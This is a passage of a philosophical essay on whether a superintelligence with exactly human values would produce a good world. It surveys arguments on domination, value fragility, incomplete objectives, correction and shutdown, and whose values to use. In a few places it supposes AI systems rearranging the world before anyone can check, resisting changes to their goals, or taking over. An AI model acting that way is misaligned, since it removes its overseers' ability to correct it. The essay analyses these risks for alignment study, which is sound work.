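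A superintelligence could preserve a lot of real human achievement by holding back. A girl who climbs a tree while her father stands underneath has still climbed the tree. But her father can leave the climb to her because nobody else needs what is at the top. Suppose the system could cure a cancer today, or leave a young researcher to find the cure in thirty years. Waiting would give her a great career, but people would die of the disease in the meantime. Few people would want that after reflection, so the system would cure the cancer. The same is true of much of the work that people are proudest of. The system could leave us plenty to do, but it would mostly be work where failure matters less.

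### Is a kind master still a master?

A superintelligence's restraint may not be enough to keep us free either. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a superintelligence that never harmed us would make us unfree. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. A dog whose owner lets it run wherever it likes is still dominated in this sense, because the owner could stop it at will.

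Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would leave us free only if it could not act against us, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into one. He considers three other proposals. The first is that the system would interfere only when it was in our interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that such interference is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. The second is that the system would ask us what we wanted and carry out our decisions, like a good government. But citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. The third is that its makers could guarantee that it would never want to hurt us. Sparrow replies that it could still hurt us if it wanted to, so we would still depend on its wishes.

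Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also show that we should not want God to exist. According to that argument, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. God could interfere in our choices whenever he liked, and we could not remove him. His perfect goodness would not help, because according to Sparrow benevolence is not enough. Yet many people who value freedom hope that God exists. Luck also thinks that a system could have built-in limits on its desires and still be an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we still consider them agents.

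Luck's argument should trouble anyone who agrees with Sparrow about AI but hopes that God exists. Someone who would be relieved to find that there is no God can agree with Sparrow about both God and AI. Comparing AI to God seems fair here. God is good by definition and engineers would have to make a machine good, but the first premise supposes that they have succeeded.

The reply that a system with our values would value our freedom is a weaker answer to Sparrow than it was to Nozick. A superintelligence can decide not to feed the farmer's pigs, but it would still have the power to interfere. If the farmer hated domination more than anything else, a system with his values should make itself easy to overthrow, or switch itself off. It would then be unable to protect him from the next superintelligence, whose makers might be less scrupulous. He would presumably get whichever compromise he liked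 best, but he could not have both an unstoppable protector and freedom from anyone who could overrule him. His neighbour would have only as much freedom as he would want her to have.

### Could people tell it what they want?

So far, the farmer's values have applied to every future the system might choose. Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that our values might not. He assumes for the sake of argument that engineers can build any kind of alignment they like, and asks whether any kind would be satisfactory if a superintelligence were to us roughly what we are to ants. He imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans.

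In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They are good at this but have never studied anything else, so when the ants start dying of a disease, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters next to the ants' colonies in order to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

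The next three memoirs describe attempts to get more help from the humans without the anteater farms:

- The humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but what they do for the ants stays much the same. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and carry on building bridges.
- The humans may only give the ants information. They can tell them where to find food, but no ant can understand infectious disease.
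- The humans may take only actions that an ant would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal treatment is off-limits.

Many ants die each time until the sixth memoir, in which they are very safe. There, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and may do anything that leaves it unchanged, so they fill Mars and many other planets with laboratories for protecting ants. The ants stay on Earth and never learn about other planets. They might have liked to live on some of them, but this would have meant changing the anthills.

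The last memoir is closest to the first premise. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like a few ants to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop very quickly. Conitzer is not sure there is any fact about whether ants would want this, because an ant that could understand the offer would have to be very different from an ant. The Council could give up and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would mostly be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

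If people are in a similar position, V(w) has no clear value for many of the futures in A, possibly including the best ones. The system could still choose one of them, but it would be hard to say in what sense you would most want that world, since no one recognizably like you could have an opinion about it.

Unlike ants, people have very general ideas, such as pain, consent and fairness, which may apply to possibilities that nobody has thought of. We can also learn, and Conitzer takes seriously the possibility that people could still give useful advice with enough time and help. But he doubts that we could understand everything important, and points out that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after physicists developed it. He also assumes that people do not use technology to make themselves more intelligent. If the farmer did, he could answer more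 of the system's questions, but he might become a very different person.

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, perhaps one that is far faster than people or far better at engineering, but still worse at some things. People might be able to give such a system sensible instructions. It could also be powerful enough to kill everyone, so he thinks aligning it is worthwhile. But there would be less reason to believe the second premise, or to trust the system to plan an entire world.

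Conitzer thinks we might be more comfortable leaving decisions to a true superintelligence if there are facts about right and wrong, because it could probably discover them better than we could and apply them where our own moral ideas gave no answer. But we might not like what it discovered. He asks whether we would be willing to let humanity gradually go extinct if the right thing to do was to fill the universe with a society of lizards. A system with the farmer's values would refuse to do this unless the farmer would agree to it after reflection.

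## How much is lost if the values are slightly wrong?

So far, we have assumed that the farmer's system has exactly his values. Suppose instead that its engineers got them slightly wrong. Most people would expect the resulting world to be only slightly worse. If that were true, it would hardly matter whether the values were exactly right, and engineers could stop once they were close.

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless something with a detailed and reliable copy of human values shapes it. To show how losing even one value could cause this, he imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but did not care whether they were true, might feel that it had helped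 a friend without helping anyone, as in Nozick's experience machine. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't quite know whether this is possible.

He thinks more than one omission would be this costly, though not every one. He also doesn't expect a superintelligence to notice the omission and fix it. He thinks human boredom is a quirk of how we evolved. A mind without it would try new things only while that helped it find a better option, and would then repeat the best one forever.

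Yudkowsky says the full defence of his claim relies on about three quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the essay mostly gives the conclusion. His examples make it plausible that we could not do without certain values, but they don't show that engineers are likely to leave one out completely while getting everything else right. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, uses "value fragility" for a more general claim, that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimization (a very hard search for whatever scores highest). On this version, the damage comes from combining a small error with a powerful search.

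### What happens to a good that nobody mentions

Suppose the farmer has ten free hours a day. He spends x of them on his pigs and y with his daughter, so x + y = 10. Suppose also that the value of his day is √(xy), so time spent on either is worth little without the other. He now gives the pigs two hours and his daughter eight. The pigs are getting thin, so he asks a system to plan his days, and tells it only about the pigs.

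| Hours with pigs (x) | Hours with daughter (y) | Value of the day, √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

His life improves when the system moves the first three hours, and anyone who tested it at that point would conclude that it worked. But the system keeps moving hours until he never sees his daughter.

Slightly wrong values can be ruinous or almost harmless, depending on the mistake and on how goods combine. If the system had known about both the pigs and the farmer's daughter, but had given the pigs 60% of the weight instead of half, it would have chosen six hours for the pigs and four for her. The value of his day would have been about 4.9, only 2% below the best. And if value were instead x + y, because the farmer was equally happy to spend an hour on either, leaving out his daughter would not have lowered the value of his day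 at all.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the Berkeley computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about what happens when an AI's goal omits things a person cares about. They imagine a person who cares about L features of the world but can change it only through a robot. She gives the robot a score that includes J of those features, where J is less than L. She would like more of every feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

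The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every feature she did not mention ends at its lowest possible level. If an unmentioned feature were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by giving up a little of it and spending the freed resources on a mentioned feature, so its changes would not have settled. The farmer's ten hours are an example, with a minimum of zero hours for his daughter.

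Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state need not even be a bad one. Their second theorem states when it will be. Let U(s) be the person's utility in a state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is possible with the resources available. For any level of utility u, consider the set of states that are possible and at least that good:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

If this set is compact for every u (roughly, if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u), then a robot pursuing any incomplete score eventually leaves the person at or below any given level of utility, provided that a feature she left out can fall low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails, because a robot pursuing certain incomplete scores could keep returning her to that level or better. The set tends to be compact when people care less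 about getting more of something the more of it they have.

This result is strong because it applies however the robot searches, but it depends heavily on the requirement that something can fall very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, because the others are harder to measure. Total value rises at first and then falls. If no feature can go below zero, the best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The mix that scores highest has about 7 each of revenue and engagement and nothing else, for a total of about 14, or about 30% less. The loss could be unlimited only if the designers neglected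 something that can get worse without limit, as suffering perhaps can.

### Extra values, and by-products

Engineers might also give a system a value that doesn't belong there. *On the fragility of values* argues that this could be fairly harmless. Suppose a system has all our values and also likes paperclips, but paperclips can never be worth more than 1 point to it in total, on a scale where a good world is worth thousands. It will never give up more than 1 point of what we want for the sake of paperclips. On this argument, our values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out completely, but the process of spelling them out is fragile. Yudkowsky could agree, since each of the minds he imagines lacks some part of our values.

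The limit on how much the extra value can be worth is essential, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward M when it reaches its goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. On the way to the goal is a stepping stone where the agent can stay indefinitely. If a slightly mistaken reward also gives M/20 for each time step spent on the stepping stone, the agent maximizes that reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. Similarly, if a man asked a system to save for his holidays, and it also placed a little value on having savings each day, it might never let him go on one.

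A commenter on *On the fragility of values* objects that the world can produce a lot of something without anyone aiming at it, as it does with carbon dioxide. This is a fair point against the theorem, in which the robot can always gain by cutting whatever people did not mention. If the farmer worked better after seeing his daughter, even a system that cared only about pigs would leave him some time with her. But it would leave him only as much as was good for the pigs, which could be the wrong amount for him, just as the modern world produces too much carbon dioxide.

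### Could people correct the system in time?

In practice, people change their instructions when they dislike the results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the person check the world at regular intervals and then give the robot a new score or switch it off. In the worst case, this is still not enough. The robot might wreck something the score leaves out, for a trivial gain, before the first check, so the person's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

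They get a better result by assuming that the robot never wastes anything, so whatever it takes from an unmentioned feature goes to a mentioned one. Each short period of work then improves the world, provided that the score always mentions the features that matter most to the person at that moment, the robot changes things slowly enough for her to react, and it doesn't stop her from changing the score.

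Suppose the farmer's system moves one hour a week from his daughter to the pigs. After three weeks he has five hours for each, which is the best split. If he notices the problem a week late, he has six hours for the pigs and four for his daughter, and has lost 2% of the best possible day. But if the system rearranges his whole life in an afternoon, he has lost everything by the time he looks. The system has made the same omission in both cases, so getting the values exactly right matters most to people who expect a rapid takeover.

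Correction helps only with losses that somebody notices. The farmer will notice that he never sees his daughter, but he might not notice a loss that made nobody unhappy.

Another precaution is to forbid the robot to change anything that the score does not mention. Any rise in the score is then a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this rule with regularly updated scores eventually reaches the best possible state, but they acknowledge that both would be hard to build. A person who cannot list everything she values will also struggle to list everything the robot must leave alone. The rule can also prevent the robot from doing its job. If it may not change the farmer's hours with his daughter, it cannot fatten the pigs.

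People could also build systems that search less hard. If the farmer had asked for seven hours with the pigs and no more, the value of his day would have been 4.6. But the restraint has to be quite strong to help. A system that picked at random among the plans with nine to ten hours for the pigs would give him an average of about 2, which is better than zero but only half of what he had before he asked for help. To set the limit well, somebody needs at least a rough idea of what the system has left out. Restrained systems might also lose to unrestrained ones.

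### A world with nothing obviously wrong with it

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), two philosophers at Forethought, worry about errors that people might happily live with. They compare possible futures with a "best feasible future", the one humanity would reach if things went better than in 99.99% of cases. A "eutopia", or near-best future, has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

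They define percentages of value using gambles. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. So if a future is worth less than half of the best one, a coin toss between the best one and extinction is better than that future for certain.

Their test case is a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere if they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science continues, and the natural world has recovered. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would be delighted to hear that their grandchildren would live there.

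Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this world could still have lost most of what was possible, depending on how its people had answered some difficult moral questions:

| What people have to decide | One way to lose most of the value | The opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| How many people there should be | A small, very happy population, if the total amount of happiness is what counts | A vast population of less happy people, if only lives above a fairly high standard add anything |
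| How to treat digital minds | Humans own them and delete them, perhaps in enormous numbers | They get the vote, soon outnumber humans, and human values disappear |
| What makes a life good | Machines that feel constant bliss but have no friends and know nothing | Rich and varied lives, if the same resources could have produced far more bliss |
| What to do with other stars | Leave them alone, if filling them with good lives would make the world better | Settle them, if people should have left them as nature reserves or if settlement spreads suffering |

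They add several other possible errors, including making everyone too alike, using up resources too early, banning the most valuable experiences, locking in society's values before anyone has thought about them properly, and failing to take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. They do not say which answers are right, but they argue that there is often no safe answer that all reasonable moral views would accept.

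History gives them some support. Many past societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and often the wrong wasn't obvious at the time, even to the victims. Today, someone opposed to abortion counts more than 70 million wrongs a year, an environmentalist sees the destruction of ecosystems, and a socialist sees extreme inequality. Each thinks we are living through a catastrophe, though they disagree about what it is. This is good evidence that societies can make terrible mistakes without noticing, but weaker evidence about people who can consult a superintelligence.

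The essay asks how often humanity would reach a mostly-great future if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to find the best one. But people might make that effort. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because people designed them. The next section discusses whether people would agree on what to aim for. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, which considers whether we would defer to superintelligent AIs on ethics, puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten.

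### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a simple model of how one mistake could spoil an otherwise wonderful world. In the model, a future has several independent features, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Each gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the future's value is all the scores multiplied together. In their example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

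With N features, the average score stays at 0.5 while the expected value of the future is 1/2ᴺ. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of the essays, gives figures for five features. The expected value is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. The value rises to about 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile and about 0.64 at the 99.99th, which the essay treats as the best feasible future. A mostly-great future would need half of that, about 0.32, and only about 6 futures in 1,000 reach it.

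In this model, getting nearly everything right is still quite risky. If engineers got four of the five features exactly right and left the fifth to chance, the expected value would be 0.5.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If each score fell between 0.5 and 1, rather than 0 and 1, the expected value with five features would be about 0.24. It would be higher still if value were a sum, because extra happiness could then make up for a lack of variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill present the model only as a toy, and it illustrates fragility but is not much evidence for it. The evidence has to come from judgements about particular cases, such as whether a world of happy, free clones would be nearly worthless.

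The assumption that the features are independent is also doubtful. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make better decisions about population too. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, Moorhouse says that linking the features could dramatically improve the expected value of the future without improving the average score on any one of them. If all five features always got the same score, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high as if they were independent, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. A superintelligence that ran everything would link the features very tightly, since the same values would determine all of them. This would be excellent if the values were right, but if they were wrong, every feature could go badly at once.

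Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and the long-term future, raised a different objection in the same comments. If value is the product of many factors, people who fix one of them will still have got many others wrong. They might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. He thinks there is far more to gain in worlds that are not fragile, by preventing a disaster that would stop things going well. MacAskill replied that this may be true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five. Engineers trying to specify values face a similar problem, because each factor they get right is a large gain if there are five, but a "nearly exact" specification is hardly better than a guess if there are 100.

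### Fussy and easygoing views

Whether common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future depends on one's moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if very few do. Roughly, a view is fussy if it counts fewer than 1% of the futures in which humanity survives as mostly great, assuming that people try no harder than they do now to find the best one. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy, and divide the views by whether they set an upper limit on how good things could be.

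Suppose first that value has no ceiling, and that twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would have about a 20-billionth of the value it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of those galaxies to be far better than almost all the others, so a civilization that used every galaxy would still miss most of the possible value unless it used them in nearly the best way. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They doubt that he meant it, but they think other kinds of mind might have even better experiences.

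A ceiling on the value of the whole universe does not help much. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so in practice doubling our resources would still double the value we could add.

The remaining possibility is that the difference humanity makes has a ceiling, low enough for common-sense utopia to get more than halfway to it. The result then depends on how one adds up good and bad. One way is to value them separately, so that a future is worth f(goods) − f(bads), where f is a function that rises towards 1 and levels off. If one star system full of good lives is enough to make f(goods) more than 0.5, then one full of bad lives makes f(bads) more than 0.5 as well. Suppose a civilization spreads across every reachable star, and one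 part in 10²² of it is bad. The bad part amounts to about one star system, so the whole civilization is worth less than 0.5, which is less than a single star system of good lives with nothing bad in it.

The other way is to subtract first and use f(goods − bads). This does produce an easygoing view, but it implies that a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness would together be worth nothing, and that adding one happy solar system would make the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is hard to believe. They also think such views can favour human extinction, because if there is no limit to how bad the future could be, even a small chance of a terrible future may outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

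A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy galaxy would barely change the total. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the strange consequence, and said that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this kind. But he thought it would probably also make near-term extinction look very good.

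The essay gives good reasons to be unhappy with each easygoing view, but the fussy views have consequences that are at least as hard to accept. On a view with no ceiling, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. And even if most kinds of view are fussy, it doesn't follow that fussiness is probably correct, since someone may have much more confidence in one easygoing view than in several fussy ones.

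People who are unsure which view is right do not get a clear answer either. The essay considers three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. Someone who found them equally likely could average these to about 0.53 and conclude that common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great, but only by assuming that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible ways of comparing the views give more influence to the one with no ceiling on value, though they call such comparisons "very thorny".

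### Can gambles measure how good a world is?

Suppose the farmer's daughter is offered a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of the best feasible future and a 1% chance that everyone dies. If she thinks the certain option is better, then common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.99 by this measure, and she has an easygoing view by definition. To change her view, Moorhouse and MacAskill have to persuade her that she is wrong about the gamble.

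A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* partly answers this by explaining that one can hope for an outcome and still think it wrong to choose it. Someone might refuse to toss the coin because she thinks nobody has the right to risk other people's lives, while accepting that the gamble was better in itself. To find out whether this is her reason, one would have to ask whether she would be pleased to learn that nature was going to toss the coin instead. I suspect some people would be, but that is only a guess, and many people may be unable to separate how good a gamble is from how frightening it is.

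 Until somebody asks a large number of them, any claim about which answer is more common is a guess.

The measure also assumes that for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption". Someone might reasonably think that a future of quiet farming villages and a future of ecstatic digital minds are so different that neither is better and they are not equally good either. That person could not place both futures on a single scale from 0 to 1.

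Using extinction as the bottom of the scale also causes some trouble. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* pointed out that a violent extinction would be worse than nothing, while extinction after a billion pleasant years would be much better than nothing. MacAskill agreed, and said the paper should at least have said "near-term extinction" and would need to describe it very specifically for its value to be exactly 0. This problem is easier to fix than the others.

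### Which kind of flourishing does the claim need?

A world can flourish by ordinary standards and still score terribly relative to what was possible. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that people may imagine something barren when they hear that a future has a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value, though it could be common-sense utopia. Its joy and freedom would be real, and it could be far better than the world today.

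The claim "If it wanted exactly what we want, the world would be good" is about absolute flourishing. If a superintelligence gave us common-sense utopia, nearly everyone would say the claim had turned out to be true, and hearing about the other 20 billion galaxies would not change their minds. Soares predicts a strong utopia, with at least 95% of the future's potential value, which also requires relative flourishing. *No Easy Eutopia* seriously challenges the expectation that values that are only roughly right would achieve that much. It does not challenge exact specification, because a system with exactly your values would pick the best future it could reach by your standards, however fussy they are.

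In Yudkowsky's examples, leaving out a value threatens absolute flourishing. Nobody would call a world good if one mind replayed the same experience forever, or if nobody was left to experience anything. So if the values are "slightly wrong", we could lose a world that anyone would recognize as good, or we could lose possibilities that hardly anyone would miss. The first kind of loss gives engineers a strong reason to get the values exactly right, even if they don't care about filling galaxies.

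The choice between the two standards has large practical consequences. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will probably have less than 10% of the value it could have. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the remaining risk would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to just 12.5% would gain as much as removing all the risk. Someone who cares mainly about absolute flourishing would find this very strange, because she would already be happy with the 10% world and would mostly want to make sure we got it.

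A reader in the discussion thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target, but questioned whether people should aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an island. The reader preferred to think about improving the ship, so that society would keep moving towards better parts of the sea even if it never found the island. Since the essays suggest that we would probably miss the island, the reader thought it might be wiser to look for somewhere very good that was easier to reach and stay in. For engineers, this would mean worrying less about whether the first set of values was perfect and more about whether people could still change those values.

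## Whose values would be used, and would people agree after reflection?

The examples so far have mostly given the superintelligence the farmer's values, because they had to use somebody's. His neighbour could fairly question that choice. The system could instead serve the company that built it, a state, all living humans, or every being that can feel. Serving one person is simplest because it doesn't require combining different people's wishes, but almost everybody else would object. Serving a larger group leaves out fewer of those affected but requires settling more disagreements.

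How much it matters whose values are used depends on whether people would agree after reflection. If everyone would end up wanting the same world, anyone's values would do equally well, even a dictator's. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people believe something like this and think there would be quite a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the whole world.

### Is it too early to ask?

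Yudkowsky and Soares think people should, for now, mostly leave aside the question of whose values to use. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call it moot because nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI. They would love to have the problem of choosing between people's values. As things stand, they expect that anyone who rushed to build a superintelligence would get everyone killed, whatever values they wanted it to have.

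Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is dangerous to ask whose values a superintelligence should have. A government that hears people arguing over this may conclude that whoever builds one first gets to choose, and race to be first. Yudkowsky and Soares think the winner would gain nothing, because it would not control what it had built. They advise world leaders to decide first whether anyone should rush ahead, and to leave for later what to do with a superintelligence that people could build safely.

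This is good advice if they are right that nobody can aim a superintelligence. But a leader who thinks the winner of the race probably could aim it is unlikely to stop racing because someone tells her it is too early to discuss what the aim should be. She may worry more if her rivals refuse to say what they would do. A believable promise that the system would serve everyone might reassure her.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such a promise could be to have a superintelligence follow the coherent extrapolated volition of all living humans, if people ever learn to aim one. They choose this group because it is the obvious one for people who disagree about everything else to settle on, and they do not claim that it is ideal.

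Arbital explains the attraction with the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object if the other programmed his figure into an AI, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But they might agree to build an AI that weighs evidence well and to accept its answer. The farmer and his neighbour might similarly accept a procedure that gives them an equal say, especially while neither knows what it will produce.

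The wish to avoid a fight also determines who is in the group. The proposal leaves out the dead because they cannot withdraw their support, though the living could choose to include them later. Young children and tribes that have never heard of AI cannot withdraw support either, but the proposal includes them because they will have to live in the resulting world, their relatives might take offence, and ignoring them would be a rotten thing to do.

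A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that people would settle on this group so easily. A rich woman might want people's influence to match their current power, an old-fashioned man might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations. Equal votes would also leave the researchers, investors and regulators involved with almost no influence, which seems a poor way to secure their cooperation.

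The builders might have doubts of their own. Perhaps 90% of people, after any amount of reflection, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. Yudkowsky calls this the "selfish bastards" problem, and Arbital gives his suggested safeguard:

1. The system works out what everyone would want.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, and uses this only to accept or reject the first result.
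3. If the answer is no, it starts again without any part of anyone's thinking that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes decide on the new result, and if the answer is no again, the system shuts down.

This might prevent something horrible, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has. The minister who wanted to know who would choose the values would probably question that veto.

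### Are other people as dangerous as AI?

Someone who thinks values are very fragile may not want to give anyone else a vote. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that the argument for expecting a powerful AI with slightly wrong values to produce a nearly worthless world sets no lower limit on how different the values have to be, and applies to humans as well as machines. The farmer's values differ from his neighbour's, probably even after reflection. So if he became a superintelligence and arranged the universe exactly as he liked, she might find the result nearly worthless. By this reasoning, most humans could be "paperclippers" to one another, which is what people who worry about AI call systems that would fill the universe with something pointless.

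People already disagree about what would make a good future. Carlsmith has friends who would be fine with repeating one perfect experience forever, or with living in an experience machine, though Yudkowsky thought either would ruin the future. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it to prevent suffering.

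Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. For several stops it doesn't matter which train you catch. Then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Reflection might make people's values converge again, but Carlsmith thinks it is too convenient to assume so. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of conflicting drives, with eventual aims that depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. This also describes people fairly well. Yudkowsky says that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, but that aims are not corrected in this way. If he is right, this applies to the farmer's aims too.

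Taken far enough, the argument implies that the farmer could not trust even himself after reading a good book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not go that far, and thinks a great many people would create a much better world than one full of paperclips. But anyone who wants to avoid the argument's conclusion has to reject one of its steps or show that human values converge on reflection.

Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone with total power. People have never all wanted the same things, and they live together partly because laws and rivals stop any one of them from arranging the world to suit himself. He therefore thinks alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. But dividing power among many AI systems would not be enough, because one that wanted staples and another that wanted thumbtacks might kill all the humans and then reach a sensible agreement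 with each other.

A reader of the essay disputed that every powerful newcomer with different values makes our position worse. Population growth has given each of us a smaller share of the world's power, yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion. This objection is good when the newcomers have ordinary amounts of power and join an existing society, but weaker when a newcomer could overrule everyone else.

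In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith argues that humans are also nicer than paperclippers, because we give some weight to what others want even when we could get away with ignoring it. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in their backyards. A tolerant society would leave them alone. If the farmer kept this tolerance after reflection, his neighbour would have less to fear from him than from a machine that would use her atoms as raw material. But tolerance is mostly about not interfering with what already belongs to someone else, so it is much less help in deciding who should get a galaxy that nobody owns.

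### Do humans have enough in common?

Many people would reply to Carlsmith that humans share far more with one another than they do with an AI. Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason for this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Any complicated part of the brain needs many genes that work together. If gene B is useful only to someone who has gene A, selection does little to spread B until nearly everyone has A. So once a complicated part has evolved, nearly every member of the species should have it.

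Tooby and Cosmides, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, make a similar argument from sexual reproduction. It reshuffles genes in every generation, so the genes for a complicated trait are unlikely to come together in one person unless they are already widespread. Everyone can therefore be genetically unique and still share a human nature. Anthropology provides some support for this. According to *human universal*, a short reference article, people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and Donald Brown has listed more than a hundred traits found in every culture studied.

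This is good evidence that people have much the same emotions, but weaker evidence that they would want the same world. The farmer and his neighbour both feel disgust, but only she is disgusted by his sheds. A shared desire can also set people against each other, as when two brothers both want to inherit the farm. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky himself thinks it unlikely that every human has the same moral questions built in. Our similarities may well be enough to make most people reject a universe of paperclips, but it is much less clear that they would lead people to agree on which world is best.

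### Would reflection bring people together?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and care enough to act on it. They think this is unlikely, even if no early lock-in or similar event prevents it.

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but we learn little from this about what they ultimately want, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both support a new hospital. They will disagree once technology can produce a life of unvarying bliss in which a person has hardly any preferences left.

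People also have reasons to fit in. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. Its president then announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have not reflected much so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

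The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are only weak evidence that people are gradually finding the right answers. We judge past values by our own, so we should expect history to look as if it has been moving towards us. The trend may also have causes that will not last. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies. If so, they could lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. Some things have also got worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and humans now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day.

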